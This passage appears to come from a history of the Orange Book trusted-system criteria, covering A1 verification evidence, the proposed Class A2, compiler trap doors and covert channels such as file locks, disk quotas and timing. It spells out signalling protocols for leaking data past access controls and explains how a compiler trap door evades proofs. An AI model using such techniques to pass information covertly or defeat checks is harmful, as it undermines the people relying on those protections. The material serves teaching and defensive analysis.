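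Printed pages need labels that people can read, so that nobody files a Secret printout with ordinary papers. The TCB marks the beginning and end of each printout and, by default, the top and bottom of every page. The mark shows the highest level of any information in the output and the categories of all the information in it. For example, a report that draws on a (Secret, Nuclear) file and a (Confidential, Crypto) file is marked Secret, Nuclear, Crypto. The TCB must be able to record any override of the default marks.

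Under this rule, a report's level is never higher than that of its most sensitive source, so a person still has to recognise the sensitive combinations that the Defense Science Board had warned about.

### Linking programs to people

The label rules compare subjects with objects, but clearances belong to people. When a user logs in, the TCB verifies their identity and looks up their clearance, which must dominate the label of every subject that will act for them. Without this limit, a clerk with a Confidential clearance could start a program at Secret, and the reference monitor would correctly let it read Secret files. The system must also notify users at once when their session's level changes and display the full label on request, which makes them less likely to type Secret text into an Unclassified session by mistake.

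Nibaldi describes a malicious program that poses as a normal service and tricks the user into revealing private information. It may also perform the expected service so that nobody notices. A false login screen, for example, could collect passwords. The Orange Book's remedy is a trusted path, a connection between the user and the TCB that no other program can imitate. The user might, for instance, press a key that the hardware always reports directly to the TCB. Class B2 requires a trusted path only for login, while B3 and A1 require it to be available whenever users need to be sure they are dealing with the TCB, such as when they change the level of their session.

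The permissions that users set themselves are weaker than the label rules. From B3 upwards, a file's owner can list the people and groups who may use the file and those who may not. Schaefer admits that the drafters failed to ask which list takes priority when a name is on both, and as far as he knew, nobody ever settled this satisfactorily. The lists also do not carry over to copies. A program that may read one file and write to another with the same label can copy the first into the second, where someone barred from the original can read it. Class A1 does not prevent this, because the copy stays at the same label.

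### Audit records

The system must be able to record logins, the opening and deletion of objects, the actions of operators and administrators, and overrides of printed labels. Each record includes the time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Records of opening or deleting an object also include the object's name and label.

Nibaldi argues that a system may be unable to prevent some violations it can later detect, because they become apparent only through complex logical and statistical analysis of the records. The records need protection, because an intruder who can alter them can hide the break-in. From B3 upwards, the system must also watch for events that may signal an imminent violation and alert the security administrator when they pass a threshold. If the events continue, it must take the least disruptive action that will stop them.

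Auditing also slows systems down. The drafters had modeled Class C2's auditing requirement on RACF, a security add-on for IBM mainframes. But IBM let customers turn off the auditing to make their systems faster, so RACF failed the requirement. According to Schaefer, it became the only product ever to receive a C1 rating.

### Recovery, changes and delivery

The Basic Security Theorem applies only to a system that starts in a secure state, and every restart after a crash is a new start. If the system fails while it is relabelling a file or updating its access tables, it may restart in an insecure state. From B3 upward, the developer must provide for trusted recovery, meaning procedures or mechanisms that restore the system without compromising protection. But as Nibaldi points out, once an uncleared user has read a secret file, the software can at best return to a state that prevents further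 violations of the same kind.

A proof can also become out of date if someone changes the code but not the specification. From B2 upwards, the developer must use configuration management to keep the design documents, source code, object code and tests consistent. The developer also needs tools that compare each new version of the TCB with the previous one, to confirm that only the intended changes went in. This guards against mistakes and trap doors that a programmer hides in an update. Class A1 extends these controls to the formal model, the FTLS and all security-relevant hardware and firmware, and applies them from the design stage onwards. It also requires technical, physical and procedural protection for the master copies of everything that goes into the TCB.

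Someone could still alter the system on its way to the customer, who would then be relying on proofs about a different program. Trusted distribution, which only A1 requires, addresses this threat. The developer must have procedures, such as security acceptance tests at the customer's site, to ensure that the software, firmware and hardware updates a customer receives exactly match the master copies.

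The Anderson panel had also worried about the people who build a system and the compilers they use. The Department of Defense left both concerns to future systems beyond A1, so an A1 developer did not have to use cleared designers or show that the compiler was correct.

### Which environments needed Class A1

A rating describes a product in isolation. The same product may be adequate at one site but not at another, so an official still had to approve each installation before it could handle classified data. While the drafters were still at work, George Jelen of the center asked how to choose a class for a particular site, and Schell devised a method.

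The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) calculates a risk index from two ratings. Rmax is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and Rmin is the rating of the least cleared user:

risk index = Rmax − Rmin

| Rating | Least cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | Authorised for sensitive unclassified information | Sensitive unclassified |
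| 2 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 3 | Secret | Secret |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret, with one category |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with several categories |
| 6 | One category | Top Secret, with one category |
| 7 | Several categories | Top Secret, with several categories |

Top Secret data rates two points above Secret data because its loss would cause "exceptionally grave" damage instead of "serious" damage. If Rmin is at least as high as Rmax, the index is 1 when some users lack authorisation for a category on the system and 0 otherwise. The index is also 0 when the least cleared user has the lower type of Top Secret clearance and the data is Top Secret without categories, although subtracting Rmin from Rmax would give 1.

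The class a site needs also depends on who writes its applications. An environment is closed if it meets two conditions. The application developers must have high enough clearances for the site to presume that they have not planted malicious code, which means at least a Secret clearance for data at Secret or above. Configuration control must also protect the applications from later tampering. If either condition fails, the environment is open. The Ware report had used "open" and "closed" to describe users and their communication lines instead.

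The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains the resulting minimum classes:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | Beyond current technology | A1 |
| 6 or 7 | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

The entries for index 0 apply when all users have the necessary clearances but some lack need-to-know for part of the data. The two documents, issued on the same day, differ on index 5 in a closed environment. The requirements document places it beyond the technology of the time, while the rationale assigns it A1 and states that a closed environment can support uncleared users on a system with Top Secret data.

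Suppose a headquarters stores Top Secret data without categories, rated 5, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance, rated 3. The index is then 5 − 3 = 2, so the headquarters needs a B2 system in either environment.

If some users are authorised to access only sensitive unclassified information, their rating is 1 and the index rises to 5 − 1 = 4. An open environment then needs A1, and a closed one needs B3.

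If some users have no clearance or authorisation, the index is 5 − 0 = 5. The center considered this combination beyond the technology of the time in an open environment, even with an A1 system. Sites with this combination had to rely on other safeguards, such as guards and clearances, or process different levels of data at different times.

People who never log in can also affect the index. Suppose a system in an open environment holds Secret data and its least cleared user has a Confidential clearance. The index is 1, so a B1 system is enough. If the site sends an apparently unclassified report to an uncleared person without reviewing it, that person counts as a user. The index then rises to 3, and the site needs a B3 system. The DoD Computer Security Center trusted a B1 system in this setting to separate Confidential data from Secret data, but not to certify that a report was unclassified.

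The index is crude because it treats the difference between two ratings as an amount of risk and leaves out the severity of the threat and the importance of the system's mission. The center chose it because every site could calculate it the same way. The center also advised sites to consider a higher class if they had many users at the lowest clearance or a lot of the most sensitive data.

By this measure, few sites needed A1. The rationale's chart for open environments covers 56 combinations of clearance and data. Three require A1, and six are beyond current technology. But buyers asked for A1 far more often than the guidance justified. Schaefer recalls many contracts that specified it for closed sites where users were cleared for almost everything on the machine and B1 would have been enough. At least one contract specified A2, a class that did not exist, so that the system would not become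 obsolete.

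## Matching policy, specification and code: the A1 evidence and the proposed Class A2, 1980–1990

At least one contract named a Class A2, which would have extended A1's proofs from a system's design to its code. The Orange Book requires a chain of increasingly detailed descriptions linking the written security policy to the design and the design to the running program, with evidence that each description matches the next. This evidence gets weaker from the mathematical model down to the machine.

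### The chain from policy to machine code

The chain begins with the government's rules on classified information, which the developer turns into a formal model. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, divides such a model into a definition of security, which states the properties the system must preserve, and rules of operation, which show how the system preserves them. Williams estimates that writing a model often took between six staff-months and two staff-years.

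The next two descriptions cover the TCB's interface to other programs. The descriptive top-level specification (DTLS) explains each operation in ordinary language, including its exceptions, error messages and effects. For a system based on Unix, the developer could expand the existing manual pages. The FTLS describes the operations in a mathematical language. The source code comes next, followed by the object code, which a compiler produces from the source code and the processor runs.

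| Link | Evidence required for Class A1 |
|---|---|
| Written policy to model | An argument that the model is sufficient to enforce the policy |
| Model's definition of security to its rules of operation | A mathematical proof |
| Model to DTLS | A "convincing argument" |
| Model to FTLS | A combination of formal and informal techniques |
| DTLS to FTLS | An informal comparison |
| FTLS to source code | An informal mapping of elements, supported by tests |
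| Source code to object code | No mapping, although testers had to analyse both |
| Object code to hardware | No proof, although the system needed features for checking that its hardware worked |

For the first link, the Orange Book requires a model "proven" sufficient to enforce the policy. The guide to design documentation in *The Rainbow Books*, the computer security center's series of handbooks, takes this to mean a formal proof. Williams takes it to mean an informal one, which is more plausible because nobody can derive a theorem from regulations written in English.

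An A1 developer needed the DTLS as well as the FTLS because the formal language could not cover everything inside the TCB. Evaluators and maintenance staff also needed a description they could read. The developer could merge the two specifications into one document if a reader with little or no knowledge of formal specifications could follow it.

The standard of proof for the link from model to FTLS depended on the verification tool the developer chose. The Department of Defense required evidence that matched the state of the art for that tool, so two A1 systems could meet the same requirement with different amounts of proof. By 1992 Williams was describing the requirement more strictly, as a formal mathematical proof that the developer could produce by hand or with a tool.

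### Specifying one kernel call

Suppose a kernel has a call, open_write, which a subject s uses to open a file o for writing. As in the Bell–LaPadula model, b is the set of current accesses and M is the matrix of permissions. L gives the label of each subject and file, O is the set of files that exist, and n is the maximum number of files a subject may have open. The FTLS might define the call as follows, with the kernel testing the cases in order.

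| Case | Condition | Result | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o is not in O | Error: no such file | None |
| 2 | L(o) does not dominate L(s), or M[s, o] does not include write | Error: access denied | None |
| 3 | s already has n files open | Error: too many open files | None |
| 4 | None of the above | Success | b′ = b ∪ {(s, o, write)}, M′ = M, L′ = L, O′ = O |

The errors belong in the specification because a program can learn from them. In case 3, each subject has its own limit. If all subjects shared one limit, a program working at Secret could open and close files to control whether an Unclassified program received the error, and so pass it information.

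The last three equations in case 4 require that the call change nothing except b. Without them, a kernel could grant the access, relabel every file Unclassified, as in McLean's System Z, and still match the specification.

The call must preserve an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Using the Orange Book's rules for reading and writing, and ≥ for "dominates", the invariant requires the following of every access (s, o, x) in b:

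- if x = read, then L(s) ≥ L(o)
- if x = write, then L(o) ≥ L(s)
- x ∈ M[s, o]

If the invariant holds before the call, it also holds afterwards. In cases 1 to 3, the state does not change. In case 4, the old accesses still satisfy the invariant because the labels and permissions are the same as before, and the new access satisfies it because the kernel would otherwise have stopped at case 2. To apply the Basic Security Theorem, the developer must repeat this argument for every call and check that the initial state satisfies the invariant.

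This proof looks simple, but it can catch a serious mistake. Suppose the specifier reverses the comparison in case 2, so that the kernel checks whether L(s) dominates L(o). A text editor working at Secret could then open an Unclassified notice for writing, which is the Trojan horse attack. The proof would fail at case 4, because nothing in the specification would imply L(o) ≥ L(s), and the developer would find the error before anyone wrote the code. If a programmer made the same mistake only in the code, the proof would still succeed, and the kernel would allow the leak.

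### Mapping the specification to the code

The mapping from the FTLS to the source code is meant to catch the programmer's mistake. For the imaginary kernel, it might look like this:

| Element of the FTLS | Source code |
|---|---|
| The subject s | The record of the running process, which the kernel looks up itself so that the caller cannot choose it |
| Case 1 | find_file, which searches the file table |
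| Case 2, labels | dominates(file.label, process.label) |
| Case 2, permissions | list_permits(file, process.user, WRITE) |
| Case 3 | find_free_slot, which searches the process's own table of open files |
| b′ = b ∪ {(s, o, write)} | set_descriptor, which fills the slot and sets the hardware's write-permission bit |
| M′ = M, L′ = L, O′ = O | No code; a reviewer checks that the call never alters these tables |
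| None | lock_tables and unlock_tables, which stop other calls from changing the tables in the meantime |
| None | count_call, which adds one to a performance counter |

According to the guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the mapping should be complete, unambiguous and one-to-one. It should show that the programmers implemented everything in the specification, and that any code without a counterpart there is only implementation detail and adds no new user interface. The performance counter meets this condition if only the TCB can read it. If users' programs can read it, they have a source of information that the proof does not cover. The developer would then have to remove the counter or add it to the FTLS and extend the proof.

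For SCOMP, the first A1 system, Honeywell wrote separate documents to justify code not covered by the specifications, both in the kernel and in the trusted software outside it. A developer also had to describe hardware that was strictly internal to the TCB and not covered by the FTLS, such as registers for translating memory addresses.

Code that the FTLS omits as an implementation detail can still be critical to security. The FTLS treats open_write as a single step, so it doesn't describe the locks. But if the code releases the lock between the label check and the change to the table of open files, another process could relabel the file before the table changes. The kernel would then grant an access that the invariant forbids. Every row of the mapping would still be correct, because a mapping shows only that each check exists, and the reviewer has to judge whether the checks work together.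 A1 also required tests to demonstrate that the code was consistent with the FTLS, but a test would reveal this flaw only if the file was relabeled while the lock was released.

### The endorsed tools

Class A1 developers used verification tools from a list that the center endorsed. Mayer and Lu (1989), in *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems*, describe the three parts of such a tool:

- a language for writing specifications and the conditions they must meet
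- a processor that turns these into statements to prove
- a reasoning mechanism that proves the statements or checks a proof

For open_write, the statement to prove would be that if the invariant holds before the call and the call behaves as specified, the invariant holds afterwards.

The center endorsed three tools. The Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM) came from SRI International, a research institute in California. It divides a design into levels. SRI also built a tool to analyse how information could flow between variables in a specification.

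The Formal Development Methodology (FDM) began in 1974 at the System Development Corporation. Its language, Ina Jo, describes a system as a machine that moves between states. The user writes invariants for the states and constraints on the steps between them, and the tool generates the statements to prove. A developer can guard against designs like System Z by writing "no call changes a label" as a constraint on steps.

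Gypsy also began in 1974. Donald Good developed it at the University of Texas at Austin to verify communications software. *Mechanical Proofs About Computer Programs* explains that the language has mathematical foundations, whereas other languages extend the hardware of a particular computer. Gypsy covers both specifications and programs, so a developer could use it to verify code as well as a design.

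These tools were hard to use. The center had no written guidelines when it endorsed the first of them, and judged those early tools by their support, stability and acceptance among specialists. In 1989 Mayer and Lu still conceded that verification systems were "not production quality tools". They asked only that a simple specification of two or three pages take no more than a few minutes to process. They listed a method for mapping a top-level specification to verified source code among the features for future tools.

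Endorsement also had drawbacks for the tools' developers. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that developers had to convert each endorsed tool to run on the center's Multics computer, and that the tools became subject to export controls. Stephen Walker, who had headed the Defense Department's Computer Security Initiative, complained that the conversions used up everyone's energy while other users were moving to stand-alone machines. By 1992, only FDM and Gypsy remained on the list.

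Williams reports that several major projects, including the BLACKER network system, benefited most from the tools when writing the formal descriptions, before running any proofs. Writing them forced designers to settle questions they had left open. Proofs added assurance. Machine proofs were more reliable than hand proofs, but they took longer and could still be wrong.

### Why A1 stopped at the design

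A proof about code has to deal with every loop and variable. Boyer and Moore's *Program Verification* (1985) illustrates the usual method with a short program that computes the factorial N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The program sets A to 1. While N is not 0, it replaces A with N × A and then reduces N by 1. When N reaches 0, A is the answer.

To verify the program, someone has to find a statement that is true every time the program returns to the top of the loop. If N₀ is the original input, A × N! = N₀! will do. This leaves three conditions to prove:

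- At the start, A = 1 and N = N₀, so the statement becomes 1 × N₀! = N₀!, which is true.
- If A × N! = N₀! and N is not 0, the statement must hold for the new values, N × A and N − 1. It does, because (N × A) × (N − 1)! = A × N!.
- If A × N! = N₀! and N = 0, then A = N₀!, because 0! = 1.

A tool can generate such conditions and prove many of them, but a person has to supply the statement about the loop. When a condition is false, the person also has to work out whether the program or the specification is wrong. Boyer and Moore compared this to locating a black body by its gravitational pull on its neighbours.

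The largest program mechanically verified by then connected a computer to a network. It had more than 4,200 lines, and its developers used Gypsy to prove about 2,600 conditions. It was apparently the program that MacKenzie and Pottinger call the Encrypted Packet Interface. From this project, Young and McHugh estimated that highly trained specialists verified 2 to 6 lines of code per working day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one specialist about 1,700 to 5,000 working days, or roughly 7 to 20 years. Young and McHugh also estimated that there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

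The drafters removed verified code from the criteria in 1983, four years before Young and McHugh published their estimate, but they already had evidence that progress was slow. A UCLA project to verify a kernel for Unix had stopped after covering 35 to 40 percent of it. SRI had worked for seven years on its Provably Secure Operating System, PSOS, and had written a 400-page formal specification. In their 1980 report, the SRI researchers suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had done little of the work of proving the code.

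### Whether a verified design is worth having

Boyer and Moore thought a verified design was no reason to trust a program until someone had shown that the running program implemented it. They particularly distrusted projects where one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specification that the tools checked. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Department of Defense had published standards authorising it. Neither was hostile to formal methods, and SRI had used their theorem prover to automate its early security proofs.

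The separation they described happened on early projects at the System Development Corporation. Clark Weissman recalled that programmers there treated formal specifications as if they were code and could not understand them. The company then gave the job of writing the specifications to mathematicians, who raced the programmers to finish. The programmers finished first, but their code had departed from the DTLS, which nobody updated, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the FTLS from the code. An FTLS written this way may match the program well, but it comes too late to guide the design. On BLACKER, the company made its formal specialists also review the code.

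Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS at SRI, defended design proofs in a 1994 interview, though not in direct reply to Boyer and Moore. He pointed out that by the time evaluators finished with a system, its vendor was three or four versions ahead, so a proof of everything from the hardware upwards would describe a product that had already changed. He also considered code proofs "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought it made more sense to look for design flaws first, because that would bring the most immediate benefit.

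The reversed comparison in open_write supports both arguments. If the mistake is in the specification, the code could be proved to match it and the kernel would still leak, while the design proof cannot detect a mistake that is only in the code. Neumann wanted proofs mainly to find mistakes, and the experience Williams reports suggests he was right about where to start. Boyer and Moore wanted a reason to trust the finished program, which a design proof does not provide. Buyers of an A1 system still depended on the informal mapping, the tests and the reviewers' judgement for assurance about the code.

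### From "Beyond Class A1" to a proposed Class A2

The Orange Book includes a short section on systems beyond A1, in which the Department of Defense expected formal verification to extend to source code. The department had learned from earlier attempts that developers needed a programming language whose meaning they could express fully in mathematics, and that they needed to refine the design in stages until the lowest-level specification closely resembled the code. For open_write, this refinement would mean replacing the abstract set b with a table for each process, then with individual slots and hardware permission bits, and proving at each stage that the new description matched the previous one. The department also hoped that tools would one day generate tests from the FTLS.

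George Jelen, whose question had led the center to devise its risk index, later developed these ideas into a full proposal, *A Stab at A2 Criteria*. He wrote it for *Cryptologic Quarterly*, an NSA journal, in 1988 or later, with a co-author whose name the NSA withheld when it released the article in 2011. Jelen stresses that the proposal is meant to start a discussion and does not represent the agency's official position. The proposal strengthens each of the weaker links in the chain.

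| Subject | Class A1 | Proposed Class A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model to FTLS | Formal and informal techniques | Formal techniques only |
| FTLS to source code | Informal techniques | Formal and informal techniques |
| Source code to object code | No mapping | An informal mapping |
| Compilers and similar tools | No evidence of correctness | Evidence that they generate correct code |
| People who build the TCB | No clearance needed | Cleared staff in a trusted facility |

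The proposal is not entirely clear about compilers, because it requires the developer to show that they generate correct code but leaves "compiler verification" to Class A3 and beyond. Presumably A2 would have accepted tests and informal arguments, and a later class would have required a proof.

Jelen also wanted the system to detect any failure in the TCB's hardware unless at least two independent elements failed at the same time. Users would have to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a fingerprint, and a site could require two people to cooperate on any administrative action. The system would have to clear storage as soon as a program released it, whereas A1 allowed old data to remain there until the TCB reassigned the space.

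### Subversion and the compiler trap door

The main reason for many of these additions was subversion, the deliberate alteration of a system's code or hardware at any time from its first design to its last day of use. Jelen ranks it as more severe than accidents or attempts by users to break in. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the change is hard to detect and usually permanent. Classes C1 to B1 mainly protect against accidents, and B2 to A1 add protection against break-ins. Jelen argues that even A1 offers very little protection against subversion apart from trusted distribution.

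An attacker could defeat the A1 evidence by putting a trap door in the compiler. For example, when translating the imaginary kernel's open_write, the altered compiler could add a few instructions that skip the label check if the file's name ends in a particular eight-letter string. Anyone who knows the string could then write from a Secret program to an Unclassified file whose name ends in it.

The proof about the FTLS is still valid, because the FTLS has not changed. The mapping to the source code does not reveal the trap door, because the trap door is not in the source code. Testers are unlikely to find the string by chance, since there are about 209 billion strings of eight letters. Tools that compare successive versions of the TCB would show the extra instructions if the attacker altered the compiler between the two versions, but not if the trap door was there from the start. Trusted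 distribution then delivers an exact copy of the master version, including the trap door.

The test team's analysis of the object code, which A1 requires, offers the best chance of discovery. But without a mapping from source to object code, the team would have to notice a few extra instructions among many thousands.

Replacing the compiler may not help either, because developers often use the old version of a compiler to translate the new one. An altered compiler can recognise its own source code and insert the trap door again, so the new version is compromised even though its source code is clean.

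The A2 proposal would require the developer to account for every part of the object code, which could expose the added instructions. Configuration management would cover compilers, assemblers and loaders, making unauthorised changes to them harder to hide. Only cleared people could work on the TCB. These measures would not be conclusive, because the mapping to object code would be informal and a cleared employee could still be a spy.

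Jelen also counts code verification as a protection against subversion, because it increases confidence that the code does what its designers intended and nothing else. If a programmer hid the trap door in the source code, the proof would fail, because the program would grant an access that case 2 of the specification denies. Code verification would not protect against the altered compiler, which adds the trap door after the proof.

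### Trust labels

Jelen's other major addition concerns integrity, the protection of data from improper changes. Class A1 protects integrity only as far as it must to prevent disclosure, which is why an uncleared clerk's mail program could fill a Secret draft with rubbish in the Bell–LaPadula example. A2 would give every subject and object a trust label as well as a sensitivity label. The trust label shows how far people can rely on the data, which depends on where it came from and what has happened to it since.

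Jelen let each vendor choose its own rules for these labels, because the government had no integrity policy comparable to its rules on classification. The rules only had to ensure that anyone who knew an object's initial label and the changes to it could always work out its current label. Under one possible policy, the system would allow changes but lower the label of any altered object. The clerk's program could still add text to the draft, but readers would see from the lower label that the draft had become less reliable than the original.

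The system would have to bind each trust label tightly to its data. Jelen suggests a cryptographic seal combined with redundant data for detecting and correcting errors. The label would also have to accompany exported data on every channel, even a single-level one, because two Secret reports may come from sources of very different reliability.

The Orange Book included a requirement only if its drafters knew of at least three working examples of the technique, since they thought it unfair to make vendors do research to sell a product. Jelen accepted this principle and concluded that the A2 criteria would need research and working examples before the government could adopt them. He expected the government to pay much of the cost of the first systems, because the market would be small, and assumed that vendors could not export them. The government never added Class A2 to the criteria, and a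 proof covering the code of a complete general-purpose kernel did not appear until seL4 in 2009.

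## Information flows that access rules miss: covert channels and noninterference, 1973–1993

A proof about a system's design or code protects secrets only if the property proved covers every way information can move. Jonathan Millen learned this at MITRE in the 1970s, just after proving that an experimental kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, he recalls a meeting at which the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covers only the reading and writing of objects, and this signal was carried by the kernel's refusal to provide more disk space. Millen (1987) later wrote that covert channels exist even in systems with an "apparently airtight" access policy, and that they had made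 access control models seem inadequate.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already described the difficulty in commercial terms. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to the program's owner. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves none. The service could write to a file in its owner's directory or send the owner a message. It could also encode data in the bill, in the locks on files or in the load it places on the machine. Lampson credits the last two ideas to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

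File locks can also carry information between classification levels. Suppose an operating system prevents a program from writing to a file while another is reading it, and from reading a file while another is writing to it. A Secret program wants to send one bit to an Unclassified program, and both can use three Unclassified files called data, sendclock and receiveclock. The access rules let the Secret program read these files and the Unclassified program write to them.

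1. The Secret program opens data for reading if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. It then opens sendclock for reading, to show that the bit is ready.
2. The Unclassified program keeps trying to open sendclock for writing. When the system refuses, it tries data. A refusal means 1 and success means 0. It then opens receiveclock for writing, as an acknowledgement.
3. The Secret program tries to read receiveclock, receives a refusal, and closes its files.
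4. The Unclassified program finds that it can open sendclock again and closes receiveclock. Both programs are ready for the next bit.

If one program's test blocks the other program, the blocked program tries again. Every access in the exchange satisfies the Bell–LaPadula properties, because the Secret program only reads downwards and the Unclassified program writes only at its own level. Adding this kind of refusal to the imaginary kernel call open_write would not invalidate its proof either, since a refused call does not change the state.

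Lampson proposed closing this channel by giving the reader a private copy of the file as soon as someone else tried to write to it. The writer could then proceed without learning that anyone had been reading. A general remedy was harder to find. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would work, but it would also rule out calls to the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed calls to programs that were confined or trusted not to leak, and the operating system had to be trusted. Its designers would have to list every possible channel and block each one, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

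Covert channels matter only where a system enforces labels. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that without labels, a Trojan horse can copy files openly and doesn't need a hidden path. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that a disloyal user with a high clearance doesn't need one either.

### Storage channels and timing channels

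Lampson used "covert" only for effects such as system load and classed the file lock as a storage channel. Later writers call both kinds covert. In a storage channel, as the Department of Defense defines it, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. The disk quota and the file lock are examples. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource so that another can observe a change in response time.

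Two programs that share a processor can create a timing channel by using prearranged times. At each one, the Secret program computes to send a 1 and sleeps to send a 0. The Unclassified program tries to run at the same times and checks whether it has to wait. On a machine with several processors, it can instead time a fixed set of memory accesses, which take longer when the Secret program is using the same connection to memory. Other programs add noise, but Lampson noted that a suitable encoding can carry a message reliably however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

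Storage and timing channels differ less than their definitions suggest. If the programs in the file-lock example replaced sendclock and receiveclock with an agreed timetable, their storage channel would become a timing channel. It is more useful to distinguish channels by their cause, as Gligor also does. Designers can in principle remove a channel such as the file lock by changing the TCB's specification, although existing programs may depend on the old behaviour. Channels through a shared processor or memory connection appear under any specification, as long as programs at different levels share the hardware.

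### Finding a channel with a shared resource matrix

In 1983 Richard Kemmerer proposed a systematic search called the shared resource matrix. The analyst gives each operation of the TCB a row and each shared attribute a column, then enters R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. Consider a small system in which every file takes up one block of disk space:

- open(f) opens file f for reading and marks it as in use until the calling program ends.
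- delete(f) removes f and always replies "done". If f is in use, the kernel does not free its space until the reader has finished.
- create(f) makes a new file if there is space and returns its number, which is one higher than the last number issued.

| Operation | In-use marks | Free space | Last file number |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | M | | |
| delete | R | M | |
| create | | R, M | R, M |

The second and third columns each show an obvious channel. A Secret program can use up the free space, as in Schiller's example. It can also choose whether to create a file between two that an Unclassified program creates, and the Unclassified program can then check whether its two file numbers are consecutive. According to Gligor, the equivalent channel through process numbers carries 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. The first column looks harmless because only delete reads the in-use marks,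 and it always replies "done".

The analyst then looks for indirect reads. An operation indirectly reads an attribute if it reads something that another operation changes on the basis of that attribute. Here create reads the free space, and delete changes the free space according to the in-use marks. The analyst therefore adds an R for create in the first column, which reveals a third channel:

1. The Unclassified program fills all the space available to it. One of its files is called flag.
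2. The Secret program opens flag for reading to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0.
3. The Unclassified program deletes flag and tries to create another file. Failure means 1 and success means 0.

This channel would remain after the obvious repairs to the other two. If the designers gave each level its own share of the disk and its own series of file numbers, the Secret program could no longer use up Unclassified space or cause gaps in the Unclassified numbers. But it could still delay the release of an Unclassified file's space by reading the file.

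An entry in the matrix shows only that a channel may exist. The analyst must discard flows that the policy permits, flows that carry nothing useful and flows from a process to itself, then work out how two programs could exploit the rest. The result also depends on which description of the system the analyst uses. Gligor compared a matrix drawn from the reference manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

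### The formal search in Class A1

The Orange Book requires a search for storage channels at B2, and for timing channels as well from B3 upwards. At A1 the search had to use formal methods, which in practice meant analysing the formal top-level specification (FTLS). Kemmerer's matrix qualified, but several developers used tools that examine a specification statement by statement. If a statement copies b into a, information flows from b to a, so the label of a must dominate the label of b. If a statement chooses between two values for w by testing v, information also flows from v to w. The tool generates a formula for each flow and tries to prove it. A failed proof indicates a possible channel.

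Most of the warnings were false, because these tools gave fixed labels to internal variables whose level depends on which process is calling the kernel. An analysis of SCOMP left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, but only one was real. Checking by hand was slow. A manual analysis of Secure Xenix that considered the meaning of the code took two programmer-years.

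A search of the FTLS also misses channels in code that the FTLS leaves out, such as the imaginary kernel's performance counter, so Gligor recommends searching the source code too.

### Bandwidth and justification

To justify leaving a channel open, A1 developers needed to know its maximum bandwidth, meaning the number of bits it can carry per second. The Department of Defense's guidance treats this as a trade-off between leakage and performance, and gives three thresholds. A modern 256-bit encryption key shows what they mean:

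| Bandwidth | Guidance | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.56 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | The TCB should be able to audit anything faster, wherever possible | 42 minutes 40 seconds |

The department chose the first figure because many terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked information as fast as an ordinary device printed it. The thresholds make more sense for documents than for keys. A 20,000-character report, at eight bits per character, would take about 44 hours to leak at one bit per second. Millen made the same objection about keys and added that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable.

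To calculate a channel's bandwidth, Millen counted the different messages that a sender could transmit in a given time. If N(t) is the number of messages that take exactly time t, the capacity is

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit.

When a 0 and a 1 each take T seconds, N(t) is 2^(t/T) and the capacity is 1/T. The general formula also covers channels in which they take different times. Gligor applied it to two channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. In one, the sender filled a system table of files and the receiver tested whether it could still open a file. This channel carried 47.63 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about five seconds. The other used the Unix rule that only an empty directory can be removed. A high-level program either added a file to a directory or left it empty, and a low-level program then tried to remove the directory. This channel carried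 0.512 bits per second, so leaking the same key would take just over eight minutes, but it would still be acceptable in most settings under the guidance.

Developers could close a channel by giving each level its own resources, though this left some of them idle. They could also slow a channel, for example by adding a delay only when the system reports that a resource has run out. Such reports are rare in normal use, so the delay barely affects honest users. Timing channels were harder to deal with. Purdue University course slides quote Steven Lipner's 1975 conclusion that closing them would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Fuzzy time, a later technique that randomly distorts the clock programs see, weakened that objection somewhat, because it reduced performance by only 5 to 6 percent on a VAX system. It slows timing channels but does not remove them.

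People outside government could not tell whether anyone used covert channels in real attacks. An attacker needs a Trojan horse at the high level and a partner program at the low level, and both must run long enough without setting off an alarm. Millen reports that Bob Morris answered "Yes" when the question came up at a workshop, but Millen gives no details.

### Noninterference

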